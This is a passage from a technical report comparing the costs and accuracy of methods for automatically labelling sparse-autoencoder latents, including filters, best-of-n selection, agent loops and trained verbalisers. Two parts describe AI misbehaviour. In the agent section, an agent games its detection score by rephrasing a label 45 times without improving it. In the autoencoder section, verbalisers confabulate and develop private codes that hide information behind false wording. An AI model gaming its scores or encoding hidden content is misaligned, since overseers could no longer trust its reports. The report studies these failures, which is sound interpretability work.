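The result may not hold for latents outside this range of activation frequencies. Jedryszek and Crook chose the range after an earlier comparison found no benefit from stability among more frequent latents. They also separately checked latents across 21 layers against known biological annotations instead of using a judge. Stable latents in the chosen range were about twice as likely to match an annotation as latents in general, but stable latents in the most frequent fifth had no advantage.

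### The price of two more dictionaries

The $0.33 leaves out the cost of training the second and third dictionaries. Jedryszek and Crook did not record that cost, but they expect two extra training runs to cost more than the $28.76 for judging the whole sample.

That seems too high if the activations are already on disk. The training data in *Probing and steering biology across Boltz-1's trunk-diffusion boundary* (Jedryszek, Xie and colleagues, 2026) contained 21.9 million residues. Each dictionary has about 1.6 million weights, and training takes roughly six operations per weight per residue, so one pass over the data would take less than a second on an H100 at a third of its peak speed. Real training is slower because loading the data takes time, but even a thousand passes at that speed would cost less than 50 cents. Without saved activations, Boltz-1 would have to process 84,074 proteins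 again, which would cost about $47 at one second per protein and $2 an hour.

For a language model, the extra dictionaries are a larger expense. With a million latents per dictionary, activation vectors of 4,096 entries and 8 billion training tokens, two more dictionaries would cost about $1,300 by the same arithmetic. That is far less than the $204,000 for judging every latent with Sonnet 4.6, and it could still pay off with Haiku at $6,800. It would waste money if the team planned to run detection with Haiku in batches, which costs only about $910 per million latents.

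A team might also predict stability from a single dictionary, as Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) did in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, using six statistics that take little compute. The most informative was how close a latent's direction is to its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. Contrary to what the researchers expected, latents in crowded regions were more likely to reappear.

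Lim and colleagues' classifier ranked a stable latent above an unstable one 87% of the time for dictionaries with 64 active latents per token, and 71% of the time for dictionaries with 256, the number in the Boltz-1 dictionary. Fitting the classifier still requires training several dictionaries once. They fitted theirs on a small Pythia model, and it worked almost as well on larger ones. On GPT-2 it ranked latents worse than chance until they rescaled the statistics for the new model.

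### A simpler filter

Jedryszek and Crook also found a signal that needs only one dictionary and the protein sequences. A latent's residue precision is the share of its strong activations that fall on its most common amino acid:

```
residue precision = strong activations on the most common amino acid
                    / all strong activations
```

An activation counts as strong if it reaches 60% of the latent's maximum. A latent with 100 strong activations, 70 of them on lysine, has a residue precision of 0.7.

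| Latents judged | Number | Passed | Judged per passing latent | Cost per passing latent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 141 | 17 | 8.3 | $1.69 |
| Stability of at least 0.5 | 17 | 9 | 1.9 | $0.33 |
| Residue precision of at least 0.5 | 25 | 14 | 1.8 | $0.31–0.36 (estimate) |

The estimate in the last row assumes 40 trials per latent, at the average price for either the stable latents or the whole sample. Filtering by residue precision costs about the same per passing latent as filtering by stability, but yields five more passing latents. Among each filter's top 17 latents, 12 pass for residue precision and nine for stability, a difference that could be due to chance.

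However, Jedryszek and Crook proposed residue precision only after noticing that it rose with the judge's accuracy on these same latents. They have not tested it on a new sample, where it might work less well.

The filter may also work because of a bias in the judge. Sonnet was instructed to start with the simplest explanation, the identity of the amino acid. A rule that compared only the amino acids marked in the five windows found the intruder in 36.3% of all trials, slightly more than Sonnet's 34.3%. When this rule replaced the judge, 16 of the 17 passing latents still passed. A short script could therefore have produced most of the results that cost $28.76.

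In 150 trials, the intruder's most common marked amino acid matched that of the other four windows. Sonnet was right in only 15% of these trials, no better than guessing. The control latents could not have revealed this weakness, because they all responded to a single amino acid. Jedryszek and Crook recommend using intruders with matching amino acids when the aim is to find latents that depend on context.

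The equivalent filter for a language model would favour latents that activate mostly on one token. It would probably discard the hypothetical latent for delays, which responds to many different words.

### What the filters discarded

Jedryszek and Crook checked whether the passing latents corresponded to real biology by having Sonnet describe each one in a separate call and comparing the descriptions with known annotations. All 17 descriptions named the right kind of amino acid. Sixteen also included a claim about the amino acid's surroundings that could be checked against the annotations, and 11 of these claims matched.

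Five of the passing latents responded to functional sites in proteins. Three activated on residues that bind a zinc atom, and one on lysines and arginines at binding or active sites. The fifth activated on the histidine in the HRD motif, a sequence of three amino acids that helps enzymes called kinases function. It activated on nine of the 23 HRD motifs in the data, and its activations were 114 times as concentrated on this histidine as they would be if spread evenly over all histidines.

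Stability kept only the latent for binding and active sites. Residue precision kept four of the five but lost the one for the HRD motif, which had fewer than the 20 strong activations that the filter requires. The data contained only about 196,000 residues, so running Boltz-1 on more proteins might have produced enough.

Filtering by stability discarded these latents because independently trained dictionaries mainly share broad patterns. One latent in the sample responded to nearly every tryptophan, and the other two dictionaries had close matches for it. Specialised latents, which respond to an amino acid only in certain contexts, were less likely to have a match. Of the latents that passed, filtering by stability kept six of the seven broad ones but only three of the ten specialised ones.

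The same can happen in language models, although Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable latents there matter less on average. Paulo and Belrose describe a latent for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its label had a detection score of 0.865, but the second dictionary contained no similar latent.

It is therefore safer to use stability to decide which latents to judge first than to use it to exclude latents. Judging all 124 discarded latents would have cost another $25.82, or $3.23 for each of the eight that pass. A team that cannot afford this can judge a random sample of the discarded latents to estimate how many passing ones it is missing. A sample of 40 would have cost about $8 and included two or three passing latents on average.

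## Small trained explainers and agents that test their own labels

A filter can pick out latents that deserve attention, but they still need accurate labels. A team can improve on the label from a single explainer call in two main ways. It can generate many cheap labels and keep the one that scores best, or it can have an agent write test sentences, measure how the latent responds and revise the label. An agent is a language model that plans its own steps and uses tools.

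### Choosing the best of 25 labels

The research lab Transluce took the first approach with neurons. *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) labelled all 458,752 feed-forward neurons of Llama 3.1 8B. Each neuron got two labels because its activation can be strongly positive or strongly negative.

For each label, the explainer wrote 25 candidates. Each prompt contained a different selection of 10 to 20 top-activating texts to vary the candidates. The program then scored each candidate by simulation on 25 other texts, 20 top-activating and five random, and kept the highest-scoring one.

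Scores for candidate labels of the same neuron can vary widely, so the quality of a label from a single call depends on chance. Five labels for one neuron in the last layer scored 0.04, 0.28, 0.86, 0.01 and 0.08. The best one listed word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB", while the worst described technical information and official documentation.

With k candidates, the average score of the best one followed a power law that levels off:

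```
average best score = limit − a × k^(−b)
```

The constants a and b are positive, so each extra candidate adds less to the score than the one before. A curve fitted to results for up to 25 candidates correctly predicted the scores for up to 50.

### Training the simulator and the explainer

Simulation with an ordinary prompted model was too slow for this many candidates, so Choi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to output an activation level from 0 to 10 at each token of the text instead of predicting the next token. The fine-tuned model's prompt contains only the label and the text, without instructions or worked examples.

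Training the simulator requires accurate labels, and picking those labels requires a simulator, so the team trained two versions. It trained the first on randomly chosen candidate labels for about 2,100 neurons, which gave 105,450 label-text pairs. It then used this version to pick the best candidates for another 2,000 neurons and trained the final simulator on those.

To train the explainer, the team had GPT-4o mini label 2,000 neurons with two labels each, writing 50 candidates per label, and then fine-tuned it on the best candidates. The original GPT-4o mini needed 150 candidates to match the score that the fine-tuned version reached with 50. But the fine-tuned version cost twice as much per token, so using it cut the cost of writing candidates by only a third.

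Transluce also trained a Llama 3.1 8B explainer on winning labels for 8,000 neurons, and it scored slightly higher than the fine-tuned GPT-4o mini. But the published labels come from GPT-4o mini, because Transluce could get them faster through OpenAI's API than from its own GPUs.

### A cost of 4.6 cents per neuron

Transluce published its token counts and totals, which fit these prices:

```
writing:  50.8 billion input tokens × $0.30 / million = $15,237
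          595 million output tokens × $1.20 / million =    $714
scoring:  2,891 GPU-hours × $1.79                     =  $5,174
total                                                 = $21,125
per neuron: $21,125 / 458,752                         =  $0.046
```

Each neuron had 50 candidates in all, so writing and scoring one candidate cost about 0.09 cents. For latents, which are never negative, 25 candidates each would cost about $23,000 per million latents.

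Writing the labels accounted for three quarters of the cost, whereas scoring was the larger expense in most of the earlier cases. The difference came from the trained simulator, which cost about $226 to simulate 25 texts for each of a million labels. EleutherAI's prompted simulation cost $96,000 for only five texts per label, so the trained simulator was about 2,000 times cheaper per text.

### Comparison with people and larger models

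One author wrote labels for 100 random neurons, using the same kind of texts as the explainer and checking drafts against the simulator. On new texts, the automatic labels scored 0.61 on average and the human ones 0.55. The simulator had been trained on labels from a similar explainer, which may have favoured the automatic labels. With an untrained Llama 3.1 70B as the simulator, the gap was smaller but still statistically significant (0.38 against 0.34).

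The comparison was also uneven because the program chose from 25 candidates, while the person chose from three on average. The person took 3.6 minutes per neuron, which would cost $4.20 at $70 an hour. Getting 25 candidates from a person would cost far more.

A larger explainer is another option, but the evidence that it helps is mixed. Paulo and colleagues saw no clear gain when they switched from Llama 3.1 70B to Claude. *FADE* (2025), which tests how well labels fit their latents, reports that labels were better when the explainer was stronger or received more examples.

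Researchers have since applied trained scorers, first used on neurons, to latents. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) used a simulator to score Neuronpedia's labels, and Transluce has released a Llama 3.1 8B simulator for this kind of scoring. Newer trained explainers, such as the one in *SAEVerbalizer* (2026), take the latent's vector as input instead of example texts.

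Choi and colleagues warn that their trained scorer might learn, and then reward, links between labels and activations that make no sense to people. Their labels also describe mainly the strongest activations, because the explainer's texts and most of the scoring texts came from that range.

### Testing labels with new sentences in SAGE

However many candidates a team generates, they all depend on the example texts. If every example contains "can't", nothing shows whether the latent also responds to "won't". OpenAI's 2023 revision round addressed this by having GPT-4 suggest counterexamples. Han, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *SAGE*, extended the idea to a longer series of experiments, with GPT-5 in four roles:

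1. The explainer reads ten top-activating texts and lists several hypotheses about the latent.
2. The designer writes a sentence that should activate the latent if a given hypothesis is right.
3. The program runs the sentence through the subject model, and the analyzer uses the measured activation to accept, reject or refine the hypothesis, or to request a different test.
4. The reviewer checks for gaps in the evidence, can order more tests in up to three reviews, and combines the accepted hypotheses into a label.

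Neuronpedia labelled one latent in Qwen3-4B as responding to negative contractions with "n't". SAGE tested "won't" and "don't", found that neither activated the latent, and narrowed the label to "can't". SAGE also tested a latent in Gemma 2 2B that responds to locks in computer code, and confirmed that a sentence about locking a door did not activate it.

Han and colleagues tested ten random latents from each of four layers in three models, 120 in all. They compared SAGE with Neuronpedia's one-pass method, with both using GPT-5. Generative accuracy is the share of sentences written from the label that activate the latent to at least half of its highest known value. Predictive accuracy is a simulation score. The table shows each model's average across its four layers.

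| Subject model | Generative, Neuronpedia | Generative, SAGE | Predictive, Neuronpedia | Predictive, SAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.31 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.17 | 0.40 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.42 | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.74 |

SAGE roughly doubled generative accuracy but raised predictive accuracy by only 0.07 on average. It writes sentences and checks whether they activate the latent, which is also how the generative test works. The smaller gain in predictive accuracy is therefore better evidence of how much the labels improved for someone reading ordinary text. The largest reported gain, 458%, comes from ten latents in one layer of GPT-OSS-20B.

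Han and colleagues don't report the number of calls per latent, but it can be estimated from their procedure. With four hypotheses, three tests each and two calls per test, SAGE makes 24 calls. One call for the first list of hypotheses, three for reviews and one for the final label bring the total to 29. Based on a separate test, they recommend starting with ten hypotheses, which would raise the total to 65.

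### InterpAgent's rounds and stopping rule

*Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) describes a cheaper loop called InterpAgent. In each round, a language model writes 12 sentences that should activate the latent and 12 similar ones that should not. The program measures the activations, and the model criticises and revises the label.

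InterpAgent ranks all the labels it has produced on seven measures. Four use a language model's judgments, including versions of detection and fuzzing. The others are the similarity between embeddings and two statistics that compare the latent's activations on the two groups of sentences. The label with the best average rank wins. The loop stops when three conditions hold:

- the same label has stayed on top for consecutive rounds;
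- its average rank has improved by less than 0.5;
- new negative sentences have revealed no further false positives.

One latent's original label was about knowledge and understanding in discussions of technology. All four revisions mentioned informal French, which the original had missed. If two quite different labels do about equally well, InterpAgent reports both and marks the latent as having several meanings.

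A revised label ranked first for 64% of latents with GPT-4o mini, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet. Each original label competed with up to four revisions, so if all five labels were equally good, a revision would rank first 80% of the time by chance. By that standard, Gemini's and Claude's revisions did about as well as chance, and GPT-4o mini's did worse than its original labels.

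The fuzzing measure adds noise to the ranking. The program marks random tokens in activating texts and credits the label when the judge classifies those tokens as the cause of the activation. An accurate label can therefore score zero, as three of the four revised French labels did.

On 26 latents, Marin-Llobet and Ferrando measured 13 calls, 16,867 tokens and $0.0061 per latent with GPT-4o mini, compared with one call, 727 tokens and $0.0002 for a one-pass label. The 13 calls consist of one for the first label and three for each of four rounds. They include none for the measures that need a judge, so the true cost is probably higher.

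### When an agent is no better than a single call

The strongest evidence against agents comes from *Automating interpretability with agents*, by Kseniya Parkhamchuk and Jack Payne. They found faults in 38% of 50 labels from delphi, such as being too broad or missing what a latent does to the output. They then built an agent with tools for testing hypotheses and steering the model. The agent used Claude Haiku 4.5 and cost between $0.39 and $1.70 per latent.

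On 27 latents, the agent's labels averaged 81.6% across detection, fuzzing and embedding scores, and delphi's averaged 83.8%. Labels that interpretability researchers wrote after their own experiments averaged 67.6%. One researcher's label covered "so far", "thus far" and "to date" and scored 59% on detection, while delphi's label for the same latent mentioned only "so far" and scored 97.5%. Detailed labels were apparently harder for the scorer to apply, even when they were more accurate.

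Because the agent could check its score during the run, it often tried to raise the score instead of improving the label. On one latent, it rephrased the label 45 times to gain two percentage points. A simple script that tried several labelling strategies and kept the highest-scoring result beat both the agent and delphi. Choosing among candidates is therefore the better method if the goal is a high detection or fuzzing score.

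An agent is more useful when the test checks whether the label marks the latent's boundaries correctly. In *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025) look for sentences similar to the activating ones to expose labels that are too broad. *Multi-shot AutoInterp* argues that some latents seem impossible to interpret only because the explainer could not experiment.

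Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Input to Output*, measured boundaries directly. Their agent, DAFI, writes sentences that should activate the latent and related ones that should not. The input score is the harmonic mean of the success rates on the two groups of sentences, so a label that does badly on either gets a low score. On 100 latents, DAFI scored 91.4% and SAGE 78.3%, but DAFI had the advantage of revising its labels against this measure.

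DAFI used 758,000 tokens per latent and SAGE used 796,000. SAGE's total corresponds to 30 turns at the 26,500 tokens per turn that Han and colleagues report. Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, used 13.3 million tokens per latent on the same task.

DAFI becomes more efficient as it labels more latents because it saves notes on which revisions worked. After it had labelled 120 latents, the average number of rounds on a separate test set fell from 4.0 to 2.4, and the share of latents that passed all its tests rose from 58% to 92%. When Liu and colleagues gave these notes to DAFI for a different model, it used 14.5% fewer tokens.

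### The budget for a million latents

The table uses Claude Haiku 5.5's full price for every language model call. As before, writing a label takes 3,000 input tokens and 100 output tokens. Choosing among candidate labels takes detection on 20 contexts for each candidate, except in the third row, which uses Transluce's simulation cost for this step. Scoring the chosen label takes detection on another 100 contexts.

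| Method | Writing and testing | Choosing | Scoring the winner | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One call | $350 | – | $2,000 | $2,350 |
| Ten candidates | $3,500 | $4,000 | $2,000 | $9,500 |
| Ten candidates, trained simulator | $3,500 | $2,260 | $2,000 | $7,760 |
| Three rounds, based on InterpAgent | $3,800 | $1,600 | $2,000 | $7,400 |
| Three rounds, based on DAFI | at least $76,000 | included | $2,000 | at least $78,000 |

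Judging by its measured cost, InterpAgent uses about 2,100 input and 1,900 output tokens per round, which comes to $0.00116 at Haiku's price. Three rounds and the first label cost about $0.0038. DAFI averaged 2.9 rounds per latent in its main experiment. Its cost in the table is a minimum because all its tokens are priced at the input rate. If a tenth were output tokens, the cost would rise from $76,000 to $106,000. Caching could reduce this a lot, since agents tend to resend their earlier steps with every call.

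The winning label needs a fresh score because the highest of several noisy scores is usually too high. Suppose ten labels all have a true accuracy of 0.74. On 20 contexts, each score has a standard error of about 0.1, and if the errors are independent, the best of the ten will score about 0.89 on average. Rescoring it would then lower its score by about 0.15 on average. Choi and colleagues found a smaller drop of 0.04 when they rescored winning labels on new texts.

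Writing ten candidates can cost much less than $3,500. If all ten prompts contain the same texts, caching reduces the cost to about $1,150. Asking for ten labels in a single call, much as SAGE does for its first hypotheses, would cost about $800. Either way, the candidates might be more alike, which would reduce the benefit of choosing among them.

Agents also need the subject model to be running, while a one-pass explainer works from stored text. With 24 test sentences of 20 tokens in each of three rounds, a million latents need 1.44 billion tokens. Processing them would cost about $44 for Gemma 2 9B on H100s and about $1,050 for Kimi K2 Thinking at Goodfire's speed. Time is a bigger obstacle, because InterpAgent took almost three minutes per latent. At that rate, a million latents would take five and a half years one at a time, or two days with 1,000 running at once.

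### Uses that justify a more expensive label

One call is enough for browsing or searching a dictionary, where the user can check the label against the stored contexts. Choosing among ten candidates makes sense for a public dictionary that many people will use, because the team pays the extra $5,000 to $7,000 per million latents only once. It also makes sense for automated searches in which nobody reads the contexts.

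An agent is worth paying for when there are few latents to label and a mistake about exactly what activates them would matter. Someone who trusted the broader label and used the "can't" latent to monitor a model would wrongly expect it to catch "won't". Labelling 1,000 such latents costs $1,700 even at $1.70 each, the top of Parkhamchuk and Payne's range.

Steering is another good use, because a label based only on activating texts may not describe what the latent does to the output. Liu and colleagues examined 215 latents for which DAFI had found good descriptions of both the activating texts and the effect on the output, and the two descriptions had different meanings for 71% of them. One latent activates on text about tourism but promotes the names of particular destinations, such as Malibu and Puglia.

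Agents are a poor choice for relabelling every latent with a low score, because many of these latents have no clear pattern and an agent may keep testing them until it reaches its limit. In DAFI's main experiment, 145 of 250 latents needed no more than two rounds, while eight used the maximum of ten. Intruder detection with Haiku costs less than a cent per latent, so a team can use it to filter out latents with no clear pattern before starting the agent.

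## Labels produced from the latent's own vector

One-pass explainers and agents start from text that activates the latent. A team has to collect this text and pay for a model to read it. Other methods start from the latent's direction, which the trained dictionary already contains. These methods can use a much shorter prompt or skip the usual explainer calls, and they can label latents that never activated in the team's sample.

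### Reading the tokens a latent promotes

*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes two methods that label a latent by its effect on the model's output. One of them, VocabProj, uses the calculation behind Neuronpedia's lists of promoted tokens, but first applies the model's final normalisation step to the latent's vector. GPT-4o mini then writes a label from the 50 highest-scoring and 50 lowest-scoring tokens.

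TokenChange finds the tokens by running 32 random prompts of 32 tokens through the subject model, once normally and once with the latent fixed at a high value. It ranks tokens by the average change in their scores, and GPT-4o mini writes a label from the 20 tokens at each end of the ranking.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared these labels with ordinary ones written from top-activating texts, using two tests. For the input test, Gemini 1.5 Pro writes five sentences that should activate the latent and five unrelated ones. The label passes if the latent's average activation is higher on the first five. For the output test, the subject model generates text with this latent amplified, and again with each of two random latents amplified. A judge then picks which of the three sets of texts fits the label, so guessing is right 33% of the time.

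The new methods did best on Gemma 2 2B's residual stream, the main activation vector that passes from layer to layer. VocabProj labels passed the output test for 57% of latents and TokenChange labels for 55%, compared with 49% for labels from activating texts. On the input test, labels written from both token lists passed for 53%, only 3.5 points below labels from texts. Labels written from both texts and promoted tokens reached 67%.

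Other dictionaries gave less encouraging results. The table shows the percentage of latents whose labels passed each test. "MLP" means the dictionary covers the model's feed-forward layers.

| Dictionary and test | Activating texts | VocabProj | TokenChange | Texts and VocabProj |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B MLP, input | 56 | 20 | 25 | 62 |
| Llama 3.1 8B MLP, output | 50 | 48 | 53 | 46 |
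| GPT-2 small residual, input | 44 | 24 | 25 | 60 |
| GPT-2 small residual, output | 44 | 43 | 43 | 47 |
| GPT-2 small MLP, input | 40 | 6 | 6 | 51 |
| GPT-2 small MLP, output | 34 | 38 | 37 | 38 |

In these dictionaries, the token lists were a poor substitute for activating texts on the input test and had little or no advantage over them on the output test. They were more useful when added to the texts, and Neuronpedia's np_max-act-logits also combines the two.

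The two kinds of evidence can complement each other. For example, one latent activates on text about business competition and promotes words about war, so it probably represents phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war". Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared the input and output labels of 100 latents by hand and found that 41% of the pairs were similar and 13% had no clear relation. In the rest, the output label either added a different aspect or generalized the input label.

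### Where the saving comes from

Gur-Arieh and colleagues estimate that collecting activating texts for all of Gemma 2 2B's feed-forward neurons takes 3.9 × 10¹⁶ operations, about 140 times as many as VocabProj requires. But an H100 running at a third of its peak speed would collect the texts in two minutes, for about 7 cents. The estimate doesn't include the calls to the explainer, which cost far more.

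Their figure for TokenChange, 9.9 × 10¹³ operations, looks much too low. That is enough computation to process only about 8,000 tokens in total, but TokenChange needs a separate run for each neuron or latent, with that neuron or latent amplified. At 1,024 tokens per latent, a million latents need about a billion tokens. Processing them would cost roughly $9 for Gemma 2 2B and $750 for Kimi K2 Thinking at Goodfire's speed, so TokenChange can cost more than ordinary collection.

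The shorter prompt saves more money. If the instructions and a list of 100 tokens take up 500 input tokens instead of 3,000, producing a million labels with Claude Haiku 5.5 costs $100 instead of $350.

Token lists can also help with latents that have no activating texts. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took 1,850 latents of Gemma 2 2B that Neuronpedia listed as dead and tried up to 1,600 inputs built from the token lists and the resulting labels on each. They activated 62% of the residual latents and 9% of the MLP ones. Nearly three quarters of those that activated did so on just a beginning-of-text marker and a single token. Such an input shows that the latent can activate, but it is too unlike normal text to show what the latent does in practice.

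Both methods can describe only what the model's vocabulary can express. A latent that tracks a token's position in the text may promote no particular words. The hypothetical latent for delays might promote "refund" and "sorry", which would suggest a label about customer complaints.

### Latents that the weights alone can describe

Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, use neither activation data nor an explainer. They calculate two scores for every token in the vocabulary:

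```
output score of token t = u_t · norm(d)
input score of token t  = w_t · e
```

The output score is the one VocabProj uses. In it, d is the latent's direction and norm is the final normalisation. In the input score, w_t is the vector that represents token t when it enters the model, and e is the latent's row of the encoder matrix, which determines what activates the latent.

A latent passes if its ten highest-scoring tokens have similar spellings and similar vectors, and if its scores are concentrated on a few tokens. One latent that passed in Gemma 2 9B has "freezer", "ice", "chilled" and "frozen" among its top tokens. Using the output score, an average of 24.0% of latents passed across the layers of Gemma 2 2B and 25.6% across the layers of Gemma 2 9B.

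These shares depend on where Liu and Deng set the cut-offs. They set each one at the median score of a layer about two thirds of the way through the model, so half of that layer's latents pass each criterion by definition. The shares also vary with depth. In Llama 3.1 8B, the share of latents that pass the output cut-off rises from almost zero in the early layers to over 50% in the last one. The share that pass the input cut-off starts high and soon becomes negligible.

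The latents that pass seem to have a clear meaning. Llama 3 70B judged the token lists without being shown which latents had passed, and its judgments agreed closely with the classification (a kappa of 0.83, where 1 is perfect agreement). Liu and Deng also paired passing latents with comparable ones that had failed, switched off one latent at a time, and measured the change in the score of its top token. The change was larger for the passing latent in 88% to 100% of pairs.

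A latent can fail the test and still be meaningful. The spelling criterion would probably reject the latent for delays, because "late", "cancelled" and "lost" are spelled so differently. Other latents may mainly influence which earlier tokens the next layer attends to, and a list of words would not describe that effect.

Calculating both scores for a million latents takes seconds of GPU time. But using the token lists as labels for the quarter of latents that pass would save only about $88 of the $350 it costs to label a million latents with Haiku, and would leave the other three quarters without labels.

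### Training a model to read the vector

A verbaliser is a language model that receives a vector and describes it in words. He, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SAEExplainer*, trained one by rewarding labels that lead to real activations. The prompt contains a placeholder token, and after the model's second layer the program adds the latent's direction at that position:

```
h' = h + (‖h‖ / ‖d‖) × d
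```

Here h is the verbaliser's own activation vector at the placeholder. The factor in brackets scales d to the same length, so that it neither disappears nor overwhelms h. Training has two stages:

1. The verbaliser learns from existing Neuronpedia labels, 10,000 of them for Gemma 2 9B.
2. It writes six labels for each of 5,000 other latents. A language model writes four texts from each label, and the label's score is the highest activation that any of them produces. Training then makes the verbaliser more likely to write the best label and less likely to write a plausible one that scored lower. He and colleagues run this stage twice.

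They compared the result with Neuronpedia's labels and with Activation Oracles, an earlier kind of verbaliser that answers questions about activation vectors. The table averages the results over two layers in each of three models, with 300 new latents per layer. Generative accuracy is the measure SAGE used, and the input and output tests come from Gur-Arieh and colleagues. In the last column, three people used each label to decide which of two texts activated the latent, for 50 latents each.

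| Labels | Generative accuracy | Input test | Output test | Human choices correct, of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation Oracles | 23% | 50% | 60% | 31.7 |
| Neuronpedia, GPT-4o mini | 27% | 57% | 59% | 31.0 |
| Neuronpedia, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 43% | 68% | 62% | 40.7 |
| Neuronpedia, GPT-5 | 41% | 71% | 63% | 37.3 |
| SAEExplainer | 49% | 74% | 67% | 43.7 |

Generative accuracy favours SAEExplainer because the training reward is so similar to that metric. The human test is better evidence, and SAEExplainer was clearly ahead in it of the GPT-4o mini labels it had learned from. Its lead over Claude was only three latents in 50, which could be chance.

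For the 8B and 9B models, training took about ten hours on one Nvidia A100, or $20 at $2 an hour, and the 27B model took about twice as long. Most of that time was spent producing and scoring candidate labels. Training also used 15,000 of the 16,384 latents in each Gemma 2 9B dictionary, leaving fewer than 1,400 new ones to label. A verbaliser like this is therefore worth training only for a much larger dictionary or for use on several dictionaries.

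*SAEVerbalizer* offers some evidence that a trained verbaliser can be reused. Its verbaliser for Gemma 3 27B was trained on one dictionary with 262,000 latents, and its labels agreed with Neuronpedia's for 52% of held-out latents and for 64% of latents in a different dictionary for the same layer. The judge was lenient and accepted labels that were only broader, narrower or closely related. With 1,500 training labels instead of 48,000, agreement was 36%, compared with 2% for the untrained model. Agreement was much lower for smaller models, for example about 5% in the last layer tested of Gemma 3 1B.

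It is also possible to leave the language model unchanged and train only a small adapter that converts the vector into an input it can interpret. Pepper, McKenzie and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts*, found that a very simple one works:

```
f(d) = α × d + b
```

Training adjusts only the number α and the vector b, a total of 4,097 values for Llama 3.1 8B. A slightly larger adapter wrote labels for latents of Llama 3.3 70B. Of the texts generated from its labels, 70% activated the latent, compared with 50% for the labels it was trained on. Fifty-one latents shared the training label "The assistant should complete a code snippet", which scored 2% on one of them. The adapter's label for that latent, about event listeners and callback functions, scored 100%.

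A verbaliser can outperform its training labels because errors in individual labels partly cancel out over thousands of examples. But on Llama 3.1 8B, the best adapter only equalled the original labels in detection scoring.

Pepper and colleagues also trained Activation Oracles on the labels used to train an adapter for Llama 3.1 8B. The Oracles scored 62% on generated texts and the adapter scored 59%. The low scores for Activation Oracles in the table may therefore be due more to their training than to the approach.

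### Neuronpedia's test of natural language autoencoders

Researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere have developed a verbaliser that needs no labels for its main training. It is one of two language models in a natural language autoencoder. The verbaliser turns an activation vector into text, and the reconstructor tries to recover the vector from that text. The verbaliser receives a higher reward when the reconstruction is closer to the original.

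In May 2026, Lin and Chanin gave the verbaliser for Gemma 3 27B the directions of latents instead of whole activation vectors. For some latents, it produced a passable label that matched the top-activating texts. They called the experiment "super unscientific", gave no success rate and had no explanation for why it sometimes worked.

They also added three ways to score an existing label:

- **nla_reconstructor** turns the label into a vector and measures its cosine similarity to the latent's direction. The scores were almost always very low. Lin and Chanin suspect a conceptual error, and one likely cause is that the reconstructor has learned to produce whole activation vectors, which combine many latents.
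- **nla_verbalizer** has the verbaliser describe the latent, then compares the embedding of that description with the embedding of the label. This worked fairly well.
- **nla_verbalizer_last** uses only the last paragraph of the description and worked slightly better. The verbaliser usually writes three paragraphs, the last of which is about the token itself.

The last two methods compare one description with another and never test either against the latent's activations. If the label and the verbaliser's description contain the same error, the score will still be high.

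Lin and Chanin correctly argue that the verbaliser is cheaper than a frontier model, but it may not be cheaper than Haiku. Pepper and colleagues measured 1,521 output tokens per second for Llama 3.1 8B on an A100. If speed is inversely proportional to model size and each description has 150 tokens, a million descriptions from a 27B model would cost about $185, compared with $175 for Haiku's labels in batches.

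Lin and Chanin also warn that these verbalisers confabulate, adding claims with no basis in the activation. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) reports that confabulation did not become less frequent with training in the original experiments. A good reconstruction does not rule it out. In artificial tests described in *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026), verbalisers and reconstructors trained together developed private codes, in which false wording carried the information needed to rebuild the vector.

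A formal evaluation followed in November, but it covered auditing a model's behaviour rather than labelling latents. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, found that descriptions of Qwen3-8B's activations revealed information the model did not report reliably when asked directly, such as a writer's native language. Some results got worse with longer training even as the reconstructions improved. A short final training phase that rewarded true claims and penalised false ones made the descriptions more accurate, but using this reward throughout made them vague.

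### When a trained verbaliser pays for itself

A verbaliser has a fixed training cost and then a low price per label, so it breaks even at

```
number of latents = training cost / (price per label from a general model
                                     − price per label from the verbaliser)
```

Based on SAEExplainer's times for an 8B or 9B model, training costs about $27, of which $20 is for the A100 and an estimated $7 is for 60,000 Haiku calls to write the test texts. This estimate assumes the labels for the first stage are free because Neuronpedia already has them. After training, a million labels of 30 tokens each would cost $11 at the speed Pepper and colleagues measured.

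The last column adds one day of a researcher's time, at the $70 an hour used earlier.

| General model | Price per million labels | Break-even, training only | Break-even with one day of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 5.5, batches | $175 | 165,000 latents | 3.6 million |
| Haiku 5.5, full price | $350 | 80,000 latents | 1.7 million |
| Claude Opus 5.5, full price | $14,000 | 2,000 latents | 42,000 |

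A team that would otherwise use Haiku would have to label millions of latents with a verbaliser to recover the cost of even one day's work. For a team that would otherwise use Opus, a verbaliser pays for itself within a single large dictionary, but only if its labels are as good as those from Opus, which none of these studies tested.

The calculation also assumes that one verbaliser can label all the latents. If each layer needs its own, the comparison depends on the size of that layer's dictionary. Labelling 131,000 latents with Haiku costs $46 at full price or $23 in batches, while training and running a verbaliser for them would cost about $28. For a dictionary of 16,000 latents, training alone would cost several times as much as labelling the latents with Haiku.

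Labelling and detection on 100 contexts together cost $2,350 per million latents. Even for dictionaries of a million latents or more, replacing Haiku's labels saves only $339 of that, or 14%, before training costs are subtracted.

### Why these labels still need real activations

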